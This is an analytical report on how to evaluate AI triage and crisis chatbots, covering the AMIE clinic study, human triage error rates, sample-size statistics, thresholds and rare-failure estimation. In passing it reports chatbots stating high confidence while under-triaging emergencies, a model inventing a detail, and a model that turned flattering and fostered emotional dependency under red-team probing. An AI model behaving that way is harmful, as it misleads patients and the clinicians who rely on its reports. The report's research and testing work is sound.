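Some of the failures came from the models. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and also recommended Australia's emergency number. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited the answers they could get. One trusted the advice because "the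 AI seemed pretty confident", which is a poor reason if other models' confidence is as uninformative as ChatGPT Health's.

Neither simulated patients nor exam questions reliably predicted how real people would do. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on individual scenarios only weakly predicted real people's dispositions and did not predict the conditions people named. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario that fewer than 20% of their users got right. The results from simulated patients in SAFE-Triage are therefore weak evidence of how the public would fare with either of its tools.

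The participants were not ill, however. They earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms that someone had already described for them, and people with real symptoms might try harder or might panic. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but think it unclear whether users would benefit. The newer models in CARE-Bench seldom asked for missing information, which is some reason to doubt that users would.

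People disagree about who should fix the problem. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues that the public needs to be taught how to use commercial AI tools. Bean and colleagues put more of the burden on the system. They argue that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and that AI that talks to patients will need the same skill. Teaching may help someone who consults a chatbot at leisure, but it is a weak safeguard for a service that must handle anyone who contacts it, including a person who can't think clearly because their blood sugar is too low.

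### The Boston clinic study

*AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several members of the same team, suggests that AI should be a secretary to the doctor and not a physician. Google has tried AI in a role close to the secretary's with patients who were actually ill.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AMIE, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models without additional medical training. The paper came out in March, and *The Lancet* published it in October. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed patients by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. It asked about the complaint, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct them, and then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.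 The clinic's doctors received the transcript and a summary.

A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen. The physician had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The physicians stopped none of the conversations. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the conversation, and 98 of those went on to their appointment.

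Physicians did add to or correct some of the conversations. The March version reports three cases. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. The count is higher in the *Lancet* version. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one conversation and physicians added clinical information in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of conversations that physicians corrected or supplemented at up to six.

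Two of the three remarks in the March version were about emergencies, the part of the conversation where an omission by the first point of contact is most dangerous. Neither met the criteria for stopping a chat. Without a physician on the call, though, they might not have come up until the appointment, which could be five days away.

AMIE took patients' histories well. Eight weeks later, doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. Physicians who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinic doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and seeing the medical record and AMIE's transcript. One of them rated a conversation "somewhat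 harmful" because, Hits Radio reports, AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing a possible cancer.

### What 98 supervised patients cannot show

Above all, the study cannot show whether AMIE would catch an emergency. Clinic staff had already triaged the patients and decided that none needed emergency care. Nobody in the study went on to emergency care either, so there were no true emergencies from which to calculate sensitivity. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. Two such patients got through anyway because the reason for the visit on file was not what they wanted to discuss. Both left the study, but a first-contact system would have had to deal with them.

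Even for ordinary complaints, the sample is small. If 3% of such conversations ended in a stop, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 98. The researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through, so neither model was used with many more than 50 patients.

The patients knew a physician was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how they behaved. Patients were probably less likely to argue with AMIE or confront it with something they had read online. Unsupervised users do both, and they have no physician to correct errors afterward.

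A deployer also cannot assume that the doctor who receives the transcript will act as the safeguard. In one study, staff emailed the transcripts to doctors, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Live supervision would catch more, but a service that needs a physician to watch each chat saves no physician time. Some services use looser arrangements. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, an Alan Health chatbot, where a physician has to rate each reply within 15 minutes. That may be too long in an emergency, and results from live supervision do not show that a looser arrangement is safe.

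The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that appointments went better than they would have without AMIE. Google's notice of the publication, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), has a title that depends on that comparison. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of the authors work for Google. This is normal for early tests of a company's own product and no reason to dismiss the findings, but it is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the study.

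The March version concludes that conversational AI "can be safe in patients presenting with most urgent care complaints". This is too broad unless it is limited to cases where a human has already screened out emergencies and a physician is watching. In October, the researchers wrote more cautiously that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the NHS would need larger, independent studies comparing such tools with current care.

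### How often people get triage wrong

A deployer might reasonably reply that the AI only has to be better than the system it replaces. Nobody expects a receptionist to be perfect, and keeping a worse system while waiting for a flawless one also harms patients. Showing that the AI is better requires knowing the existing system's error rate, and published rates for human triage vary widely.

A systematic review of out-of-hours telephone triage, covering research up to March 2010, found that triage was safe in 97% of contacts with real patients across thirteen observational studies. Most callers are not seriously ill, so almost any decision about them is safe. Triage was safe for 89% of highly urgent patients, and in 46% of contacts in studies where actors rang with high-risk complaints.

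*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) tested 17 out-of-hours centres in the Netherlands using actors. The actors made 357 calls, presenting each of seven cases three times to every centre, without revealing that they were acting. Staff reached the right triage outcome in 58% of the calls. On average, they asked 21% of the questions that the researchers considered obligatory.

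ChatGPT Health's 48% on emergencies can't be soundly compared with the 97% or the 46%, because the cases, the scales and the definitions of a safe answer all differ. Comparing it with the 97% would make it look far more dangerous than a nurse, while comparing it with the 46% would make it look just as good. Researchers also choose the mix of calls that actors make, as they do with vignettes.

Later Dutch research is closer to the case of our man with the tight chest. It compared the urgency assigned to calls about chest discomfort at out-of-hours services with the callers' eventual diagnoses. Among patients with a heart attack, unstable angina or another life-threatening condition, the semi-automatic triage protocol rated the urgency too low in 27% of cases. Nurses could overrule the protocol, and their changes reduced that share to 14%. Caution also had a downside, since only 18% of the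 callers whom the service rated as urgent had one of these conditions.

The Dutch figures show why it matters what the AI replaces. Software that replaces a nurse using a protocol needs a rate of dangerous misses below 14%. Removing the nurse and keeping the protocol might nearly double that rate, to 27%, and even that figure depended on nurses to ask the questions and enter the answers.

Patient records show a lower rate of error, partly because they contain only what somebody wrote down. *Patient safety in out-of-hours primary care* reviewed 1,145 contacts and found ten safety incidents among the 412 that ended in telephone advice, or 2.4 per 100. Across all types of contact, the rate was 4.6 per 100 for high-risk patients and 1.6 for everyone else. Deaths would be the clearest measure, but few studies count them. *Telephone consultation and triage*, a review by Bunn, Byrne and Kendall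 (2004), included two studies that reported deaths, and these found no difference between nurse triage and normal care.

None of these figures covers GP receptionists, and the nearest evidence concerns the telephone operators on 1733, Belgium's out-of-hours number. Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021), in *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, report that operators in a trial run classed 30% of calls as an "unclear problem", although the problem was unclear in only 11.9% of cases. After the service revised the category, operators put 756 of 11,622 calls in it, or about 6.5%. This suggests that a protocol's wording strongly affects how operators sort calls, but it does not show how many emergencies they missed.

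An English practice that wants to claim its chatbot improves on its receptionists should therefore measure the receptionists first. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) used a single assessment tool to score recorded calls handled by GPs, nurses and other physicians. Assessors could score receptionists' calls and chatbot transcripts in a similar way. They would also need to count the people who never reached either, because some may give up in the eight o'clock queue or at the chatbot's login page.

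### Research under way in English practices

A four-year study of the AI triage product PATCHS and an evaluation planned by Shaw and colleagues may fill part of this gap. The most useful result either could produce is under-triage rates for software and for staff dealing with the same kinds of patient.

NHS England allowed 21 months between announcing the faster rollout of its own tool and offering it to every user of the NHS App, which is less than half the length of a four-year study. The evaluation by Shaw and colleagues, due in January 2027, should end in time to influence the later stages of the rollout, provided that NHS England is willing to change its dates.

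Both projects also need to show who gains and who loses. Alamoudi and colleagues raise equity as a concern about AI triage in general practice, and the Boston study illustrates the problem. Participants needed English as a primary language, an account on the clinic's website and a computer, because the screen-sharing did not work with phones. About half were under 50, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. Even after this selection, roughly 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems, and supervisors noticed that older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had longer lists of medicines.

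The patients such a study leaves out are often those a wrong triage decision could harm most. A system could lower the average error rate by serving confident typists well, yet serve an 80-year-old with poor English worse than before. It could also help her if enough other people went online that her call was answered sooner. Neither effect is visible in an average, so researchers have to report error rates separately by age, language and disability, and include the people who gave up.

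### What each study design lets a deployer claim

Regulators require some evidence before launch, but a deployer should publicly claim only what its studies support. The study designs below are ordered from weakest to strongest as evidence about real use.

1. **Vignettes.** The deployer can say that a particular version of the system gave the agreed disposition on a particular set of cases, but nothing about the error rate among patients.

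2. **Simulated patients.** If a language model plays the patient, the deployer can say that the system asked sensible questions of a cooperative and articulate caller. After the results of Bean and colleagues, it shouldn't say that the public would get the same benefit.

3. **Randomised trials with scenarios.** When members of the public act out cases with the system or with their usual sources, the deployer can claim that people chose better, or no worse, with its help. The claim covers those scenarios and people who were not ill.

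4. **Silent running.** The system processes real requests, but staff make every decision and patients never see its answers. The deployer can then report how often the two disagreed and, after following up the patients, which was right. It cannot say whether patients would have understood the advice or taken it.

5. **Supervised use.** The Boston study belongs here. It supports a claim that patients will use the system and that supervisors seldom had to intervene, for the kinds of patient it admitted and with that level of supervision. Removing the supervisor requires new evidence.

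6. **Undercover test calls.** Actors present the same emergencies to the AI service and to the staffed one, as Derkx and colleagues did with Dutch call centres. The deployer can claim that its whole service, including the queue and the handover, deals with those emergencies better than staff do. It still can't say how often such emergencies go wrong in ordinary use.

7. **Comparisons before and after launch.** With hospital and death records linked to each request, the deployer can report how often patients came to harm after being sent to a lower level of care. It can say that harm fell after the launch, but not that the AI caused the fall, since staffing, demand and the season may have changed as well.

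8. **Randomised rollout.** Practices receive the system in an order decided by lot, and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting. This is the design that best supports the words "safer than the system it replaces". The claim holds only for harms common enough to count, and for the version of the system that the practices used.

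## Counting rare failures and setting the threshold

The worst triage errors may be too rare for even a randomised rollout to measure. If a deployer tests a system on emergencies and it misses none, how reassuring that is depends first on how many emergencies were in the test.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

Let p be the chance that the system under-triages an emergency, and suppose the deployer tests it on n independent emergencies, so that the result of one gives no clue to the next. The chance of no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the system misses 1 emergency in 100, it still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a miss, so a clean result on 100 cases is unremarkable. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

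(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after zero failures in n independent cases is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications during the boom in keyhole surgery. They said it was valid for more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

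To show that a system under-triages fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, a deployer needs to test it on about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. If 1% of contacts are emergencies, a deployer testing on ordinary traffic needs about 300,000 contacts to get 3,000 emergencies.

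The NHS App sends that many visits to online consultation services in under three days. A practice the size of Wealden Ridge, receiving requests at the average rate for England, would need roughly eight years to receive that many. A national service therefore has the volume, but the patients whose emergencies were missed are among those the system told to wait, and nobody can count them without linking their requests to later hospital and death records.

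A rough estimate of sensitivity needs far fewer cases. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates how many true cases a researcher needs to judge software that sorts text. If sensitivity is around 90%, about 140 true cases are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. If 1% of contacts are emergencies, that requires about 14,000 contacts, which a group of practices could collect in a few months. But the resulting range, from 85% to 95%, covers miss rates from 1 in 20 to more than 1 in 7, so the estimate is too rough to test a target of 1 in 1,000.

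The upper bound is also easy to misuse. After 3,000 clean cases, the true miss rate may be far below the upper bound of 1 in 1,000. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in a later decision. A manager who compared 3/n for a new system with the average miss rate for nurses would reject a good system merely because its pilot was small.

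The rule also applies only to cases like the ones tested. ChatGPT Health had no misses in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, which would put its miss rate below 2.4%, but its results on asthma were far worse. Similarly, a perfect score on patients who write "crushing chest pain" sets no limit on misses among patients who write "a bit chesty". Kaur explains that the failures may all occur in cases that are rare in the test but common in real use, so a test without failures sets no limit on the failure rate in use unless separate evidence shows that the two populations match.

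### Why 960 answers may count as 113

Those 128 responses were not independent either, since they were variations on a few written cases. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such repetition:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the number of answers per case, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which Anglin defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, the variations behave like separate cases. If ρ is 1, every variation of a case gets the same result, so fifteen of the sixteen answers are redundant.

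The ChatGPT Health study had 960 responses in groups of 16. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 for illustration, the divisor is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 960 responses give about as much information as 113 independent cases. Treating the two versions of each scenario as one group of 32 would reduce the effective number to about 58. The true correlation could be higher than 0.5, because the variations seldom changed the answer.

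*Who Gets Named* (2026), for example, studied which individuals language models name in their answers. It collected 2,400 responses, 20 to each prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.258, but it reduced the effective sample size to 407.

The correction comes from a formula for variance, so putting the effective number straight into the rule of three gives only a rough answer. Kaur recommends a model that represents the clustering directly. A dataset's effective size also depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A figure of 113 for overall accuracy may therefore not hold for under-triage of emergencies, where the ChatGPT Health study had only four vignettes.

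Product makers can avoid most of the problem by writing more cases and fewer variations of each. They should also report the number of cases beside the number of answers, which takes no extra work. Kaur examined nine public safety documents from AI developers and found that none gave the information about clustering that readers need to interpret the results.

### The cost of proving an AI no worse than nurses

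A deployer who wants to replace staff with AI has to compare the AI's miss rate with the staff's, which takes far more data than putting an upper bound on the AI's rate alone. The usual design is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new system is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

Suppose nurses and the AI both miss 5% of emergencies, and the deployer will tolerate a difference of up to one percentage point. The deployer wants a 90% chance of passing an AI that really is as good as the nurses (90% power), and no more than a 2.5% chance of passing one that is a full point worse (a one-sided 2.5% test). These two requirements correspond to 1.28 and 1.96 on the normal curve, and the number of emergencies needed in each arm is

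(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 10,000

If 1% of contacts are emergencies, that means a million contacts handled by nurses and another million by the AI. If whole practices switch to the AI together, as they would in a randomised rollout, the clustering correction applies as well. With 50 emergencies per practice and a within-practice correlation of only 0.01, each arm would need about 15,000 emergencies.

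The margin affects the total more than anything else. Doubling it to two points cuts the requirement to about 2,500 per arm, and halving it quadruples the requirement. In 10,000 emergencies, a one-point increase means 100 extra people sent to the wrong level of care, and whoever chooses that margin is deciding that this would be acceptable.

The trial can be smaller if the AI is better than the nurses. If it missed 4% of emergencies and they missed 5%, about 2,300 emergencies per arm would be enough with the one-point margin. The deployer could also reduce the number needed by running the AI silently on calls that nurses are already answering, so that every emergency tests both. If half the emergencies that each misses are also missed by the other, about 5,300 emergencies in total would be enough, instead of 20,000. The deployer would still need evidence that patients follow the AI's advice.

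Few services will run a trial this large, and demanding one from each practice would be unreasonable. A national health service, or several makers pooling their data, could run one. Until that happens, "as safe as a nurse" is a claim about average performance with a wide margin of error.

### Five missed or one missed

Many systems calculate a risk score and escalate everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. The table compares two thresholds for an imaginary system that handles 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are emergencies.

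| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 75% |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 990 | 2,475 |
| Real emergencies among those escalated | 1 in 11 | 1 in 26 |

The lower threshold finds four more emergencies but raises 1,485 more false alarms, or about 371 for each extra emergency found. The right choice of threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm, which these figures don't show.

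Let C_missed be the cost of missing an emergency and C_false the cost of a false alarm, where cost includes suffering as well as money. For a patient whose chance of having an emergency is p, sending them away has an expected cost of p × C_missed, and escalating them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Escalating is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which is when

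p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should escalate anyone with more than a 1% chance of having one. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The lower setting escalates 1,489 more people, of whom four (about 0.27%) have emergencies. Escalating them is right only if a missed emergency is more than about 371 times as bad as a false alarm.

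The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, which statisticians call calibration. If the system estimates a 0.1% risk for a group of patients when 2% of them are seriously ill, it will send them away under almost any sensible weighting of errors. The ChatGPT Health results showed that a chatbot's stated confidence is no substitute for calibrated probabilities.

The rule also ignores that, in practice, the thousandth false alarm does more harm than the first. If a nurse spends five minutes on each, false alarms take up about 83 hours of nursing time at the higher threshold and about 206 at the lower one. At the lower threshold, only one in every 26 alerts is a real emergency, so staff may start to skim them. If they wrongly dismissed five of the 99 emergencies flagged at that threshold, six patients would go without help, compared with five at the higher threshold if staff checked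 its alerts properly.

Kaur applies similar reasoning to the decision to release a model at all. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to fail 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 2,000. The regulator would need to see 9,204 trials without a failure before release became the better choice. Seeing 520 should hardly change the regulator's estimate, because a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of getting through 520 trials without a failure.

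### Who sets the costs and who bears them

Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad one type of error is relative to the other, even if nobody has written it down. The product maker usually sets the threshold because it controls the clinical logic and the escalation triggers. The deployer then changes the threshold's effect by deciding how many appointments and staff are available for each level of urgency.

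Neither directly bears most of the harm or extra work when the system is wrong. A missed emergency harms the patient and their family. A false alarm frightens the patient and may cost them a day's pay, but most of the work falls on the receptionist, duty doctor, ambulance crew or emergency department that receives the case. Other patients then wait longer, possibly including one whose emergency the system did catch.

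Makers have reasons to set the threshold too low or too high. A maker worried about blame can lower it until the system misses almost no urgent cases, leaving another organisation to handle the false alarms. A GP practice also has a reason to prefer a low threshold, since patients sent needlessly to the emergency department don't take up its appointments. But a maker selling to practices that want fewer calls has a reason to raise it.

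The people who receive the escalated cases should help set the threshold, because they know how many alerts they can check properly. A maker can't learn this from its own test results, but it should publish sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds so that deployers can compare the options. The threshold should also vary by complaint, since a two-day delay rarely matters for a sore throat but may be fatal for chest tightness.

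### A high score that leaves the threshold open

Much of the research on AI triage reports the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which can be calculated without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the serious outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect ranking.

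*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. It could pool results from only four, which tested models for predicting critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. The pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898), and the expected range for a new hospital was 0.803 to 0.922. Conventional triage had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same four studies, and the AI model did better in each.

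That is good evidence that the models rank emergency patients better than the usual scales do. It doesn't show whether any of them is safe, because AUC summarises performance over every threshold and a service has to choose one. The two settings in the table could belong to the same system, with the same AUC, yet one misses five times as many emergencies as the other. AUC also doesn't measure calibration. Dividing every risk score by ten would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but with a fixed threshold the system would send many more sick patients home.

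The pooled figure also comes from a different setting. Its four studies, dated 2018 to 2021, covered patients who had already reached a hospital, where staff can measure blood pressure and oxygen. Only four of the review's 27 studies took place outside emergency departments (two in urgent or primary care intake and two in telephone or virtual services), and none of these four were in the quantitative analysis. Ashour and colleagues also judged only one of 14 prediction-model studies to be at low risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in analysis and validation. Among studies of symptom checkers that patients use themselves, those that reported a threshold found sensitivity above 90% for urgent conditions, with lower specificity and more over-triage.

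The paper does try to convert its results into numbers of patients. It projects that AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency department visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even at worst, that is ten additional false alarms per additional illness caught, against 371 in the worked example. The figures differ because the projections compare an AI with a weaker method, whereas the example moves the threshold of one system, and because critical illness is more common in an emergency department than emergencies are among online requests. For studies that gave no rate of critical illness, the projections typically assume 5% to 10%. A practice that planned for ten false alarms per emergency from its website could therefore be badly short of staff.

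### Reaching rare failures faster

Few makers can wait for 3,000 emergencies, so researchers have looked for ways to concentrate testing where failures are likely, such as using cases that have already gone wrong. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* drew on incidents recorded by IVO, Sweden's health and social care inspectorate, between 2010 and 2021. The researchers turned 69 incidents into vignettes and analysed 64, most of which needed immediate care. Several testers entered each case into the tool, which gave a safe answer in 94% of runs. The rate was 96% for cases that needed immediate care, but only 78% for cases one level less urgent.

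All 64 of these cases had led to harm under the existing service, so they test a system harder than 64 ordinary emergencies would. For the same reason, the result can't be read as a miss rate for ordinary use. The cases also came from mistakes that people made, which may differ from the ones software makes. The study's confidence interval, 91% to 96%, is about what 390 independent runs would give, but these runs repeat the same 64 cases roughly six times each. If runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 390 runs give about as much information as 110 independent cases, and the interval widens to roughly 89% to 98%.

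Another approach is to have an expert search for failures, changing the wording after each answer. Kaur shows that a search that finds nothing can be strong evidence of safety if such searches usually succeed against unsafe systems and rarely against acceptable ones. If they succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one search that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth. Achieving the same reduction with fixed test questions would take thousands of them. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the search cuts the odds by only a third. Testers therefore need to try their method on a system they know to be unsafe and on one they know to be acceptable, but few do. Even a search with a hundred messages counts as one trial, because each message depends on the answers before it.

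Statistical methods can reduce the number of answers needed. If a model tells one particular patient to wait once in 10,000 answers, ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure that rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers often, then weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method, called importance sampling, could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

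This works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how, when the unsafe version rarely produces a failure that the original does produce, the few examples get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. This is a concern for triage because a model altered to be reckless may not reproduce a careful, well-argued answer that discounts one warning sign.

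In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model by sampling from the original. They use the model's internal activity to identify half-finished answers that appear more likely to end in failure, and repeatedly shift effort towards them. If those signals are misleading, the effort goes to the wrong answers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) caution that existing estimators can give a systematically biased figure for the rarest events or wrongly return zero, which is an especially dangerous error in a safety test.

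Measuring how a model's answers to a single message vary doesn't account for the variation among patients. ChatGPT Health failed almost every time on one asthma message, but we don't know how many people write messages like it, and we can't find out by resampling the model.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) come closer by studying how the probability of failure varies between messages. They measure the probability that the model misbehaves on each message in a test set, even if it is tiny. They take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that they should fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of messages, and extend the line to a much larger number of messages, such as 90,000. The line then gives the failure probability to expect from the worst of those messages.

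The team, mostly from Anthropic, tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 messages to 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst message, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a product or show that one needs more testing, but a forecast that may be off by a factor of ten can't support a promise of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000.

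The maker of a triage product could apply the method to real messages from patients who turned out to have emergencies. The forecast assumes that future messages come from the same population as the test messages, and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the extreme tail. The first assumption fails if the product moves from one practice to a national app. The second fails if the errors come from one unusual word, such as "chesty", that nobody in the test set wrote. The ten worst messages then won't show the fault, and the line drawn through them will miss it.

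## Crisis lines and messages about suicide

A test that scores one message at a time can miss a suicidal person, because the signs may be spread across several messages. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay at two in the morning. She apologises for being slow and says she isn't sleeping, and an hour later she mentions that a friend is taking her cat. Neither remark is alarming alone, but together they are a reason to set the essay aside and ask how she is.

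### From noticing to handing over

A crisis counsellor first has to notice the signs, and people seldom state them plainly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 GP consultations in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. AI also responds less well to hints than to plain statements. In another study the paper cites, the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

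The counsellor then asks the student directly whether she is thinking about suicide, because a vague question makes it easy for her to say she is fine. A chatbot may offer sympathy and sleep tips without asking, much as the models in CARE-Bench gave advice when they should have asked for more information.

If a texter says she is thinking about suicide, the counsellor has to find out how close she is to acting. The American charity Crisis Text Line considers a texter to be at imminent risk if she has suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less, according to its *Embracing AI to Save Lives*. An AI can ask about all four and still misjudge the answers, but so can professionals. Peart and colleagues quote figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or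 no immediate risk at their last contact.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated crisis conversations, and one model returned nothing in 7.5% of them. Its safety filter cut off 34.2% of the conversations in which the user's distress was escalating but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A chatbot can also keep someone talking without helping them. When testers spent about 40 exchanges trying to draw harmful responses from one Google model, it began to flatter and agree with them in 15 of 20 conversations and encouraged emotional dependency in ten.

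Most crisis conversations should end without anyone sending emergency help. Counsellors on 988, the American suicide and crisis line, aim for the least invasive safety plan possible and contact emergency services only in select cases, according to Vibrant Emotional Health (2024), the non-profit that runs the network. When a caller needs help from someone else, the counsellor stays with the caller and arranges it. A chatbot can pass a user to someone else only if its maker or deployer has set that up beforehand.

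### Fifteen chatbots and 28 emergencies

In March and April 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested only how well chatbots judged urgency. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of illness and danger, such as depression in a parent who can no longer look after the children. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four cases, which needed routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24–48 hours or immediate emergency care. One of the psychiatrists checked all 112 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each case as a message from the patient or someone close to them, including every fact that affected the urgency.

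The prompt defined the four levels and instructed the chatbot to pick one, explain the choice and state its confidence. It also included the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions."

The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), each time assigning them to the 24–48 hour level. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the 415 responses concern only 28 cases. Two models, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of the 23 errors. Seven models made none, but by the rule of three, a model with no errors on 28 emergencies could still have a true error rate of about one in ten.

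Suicide was the main danger in six of the 28 emergencies, and every chatbot that answered recognised them. The case missed most often was a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone, which seven of the 15 chatbots missed. Five missed an agitated, wandering dementia patient with delirium. In most of the errors, the chatbot described the collapse accurately but chose the lower level, often because the person had no suicidal plan or was not violent. The models seem to have learned the best-known signs of a psychiatric emergency and to judge a case less urgent when those signs are absent, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences.

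The chatbots rated their confidence as "high" for all 23 errors, but they gave the same rating in 95.6% of all their answers. The rating was therefore no more useful for spotting errors than ChatGPT Health's confidence score.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 erred in the other direction by being too urgent. The chatbots sent nearly half of the people who needed an assessment within 24–48 hours to emergency care instead, and they got only 19.6% of the one-week cases right. Some of these errors reflect real ambiguity in the cases, since pairs of clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time. Only one of the 50 clinicians was recorded as a psychiatrist, though the specialty of most was unknown. Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs two of the paper's authors.

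Over-triage by a crisis service can send police to someone's home. CBS News reports that about 1% of 988 callers receive an emergency visit they did not agree to, while around one in five adults worry that contacting 988 would bring the police or force them into hospital. A chatbot that escalated as readily as these 15 could make that fear more reasonable and deter the people it was meant to help.

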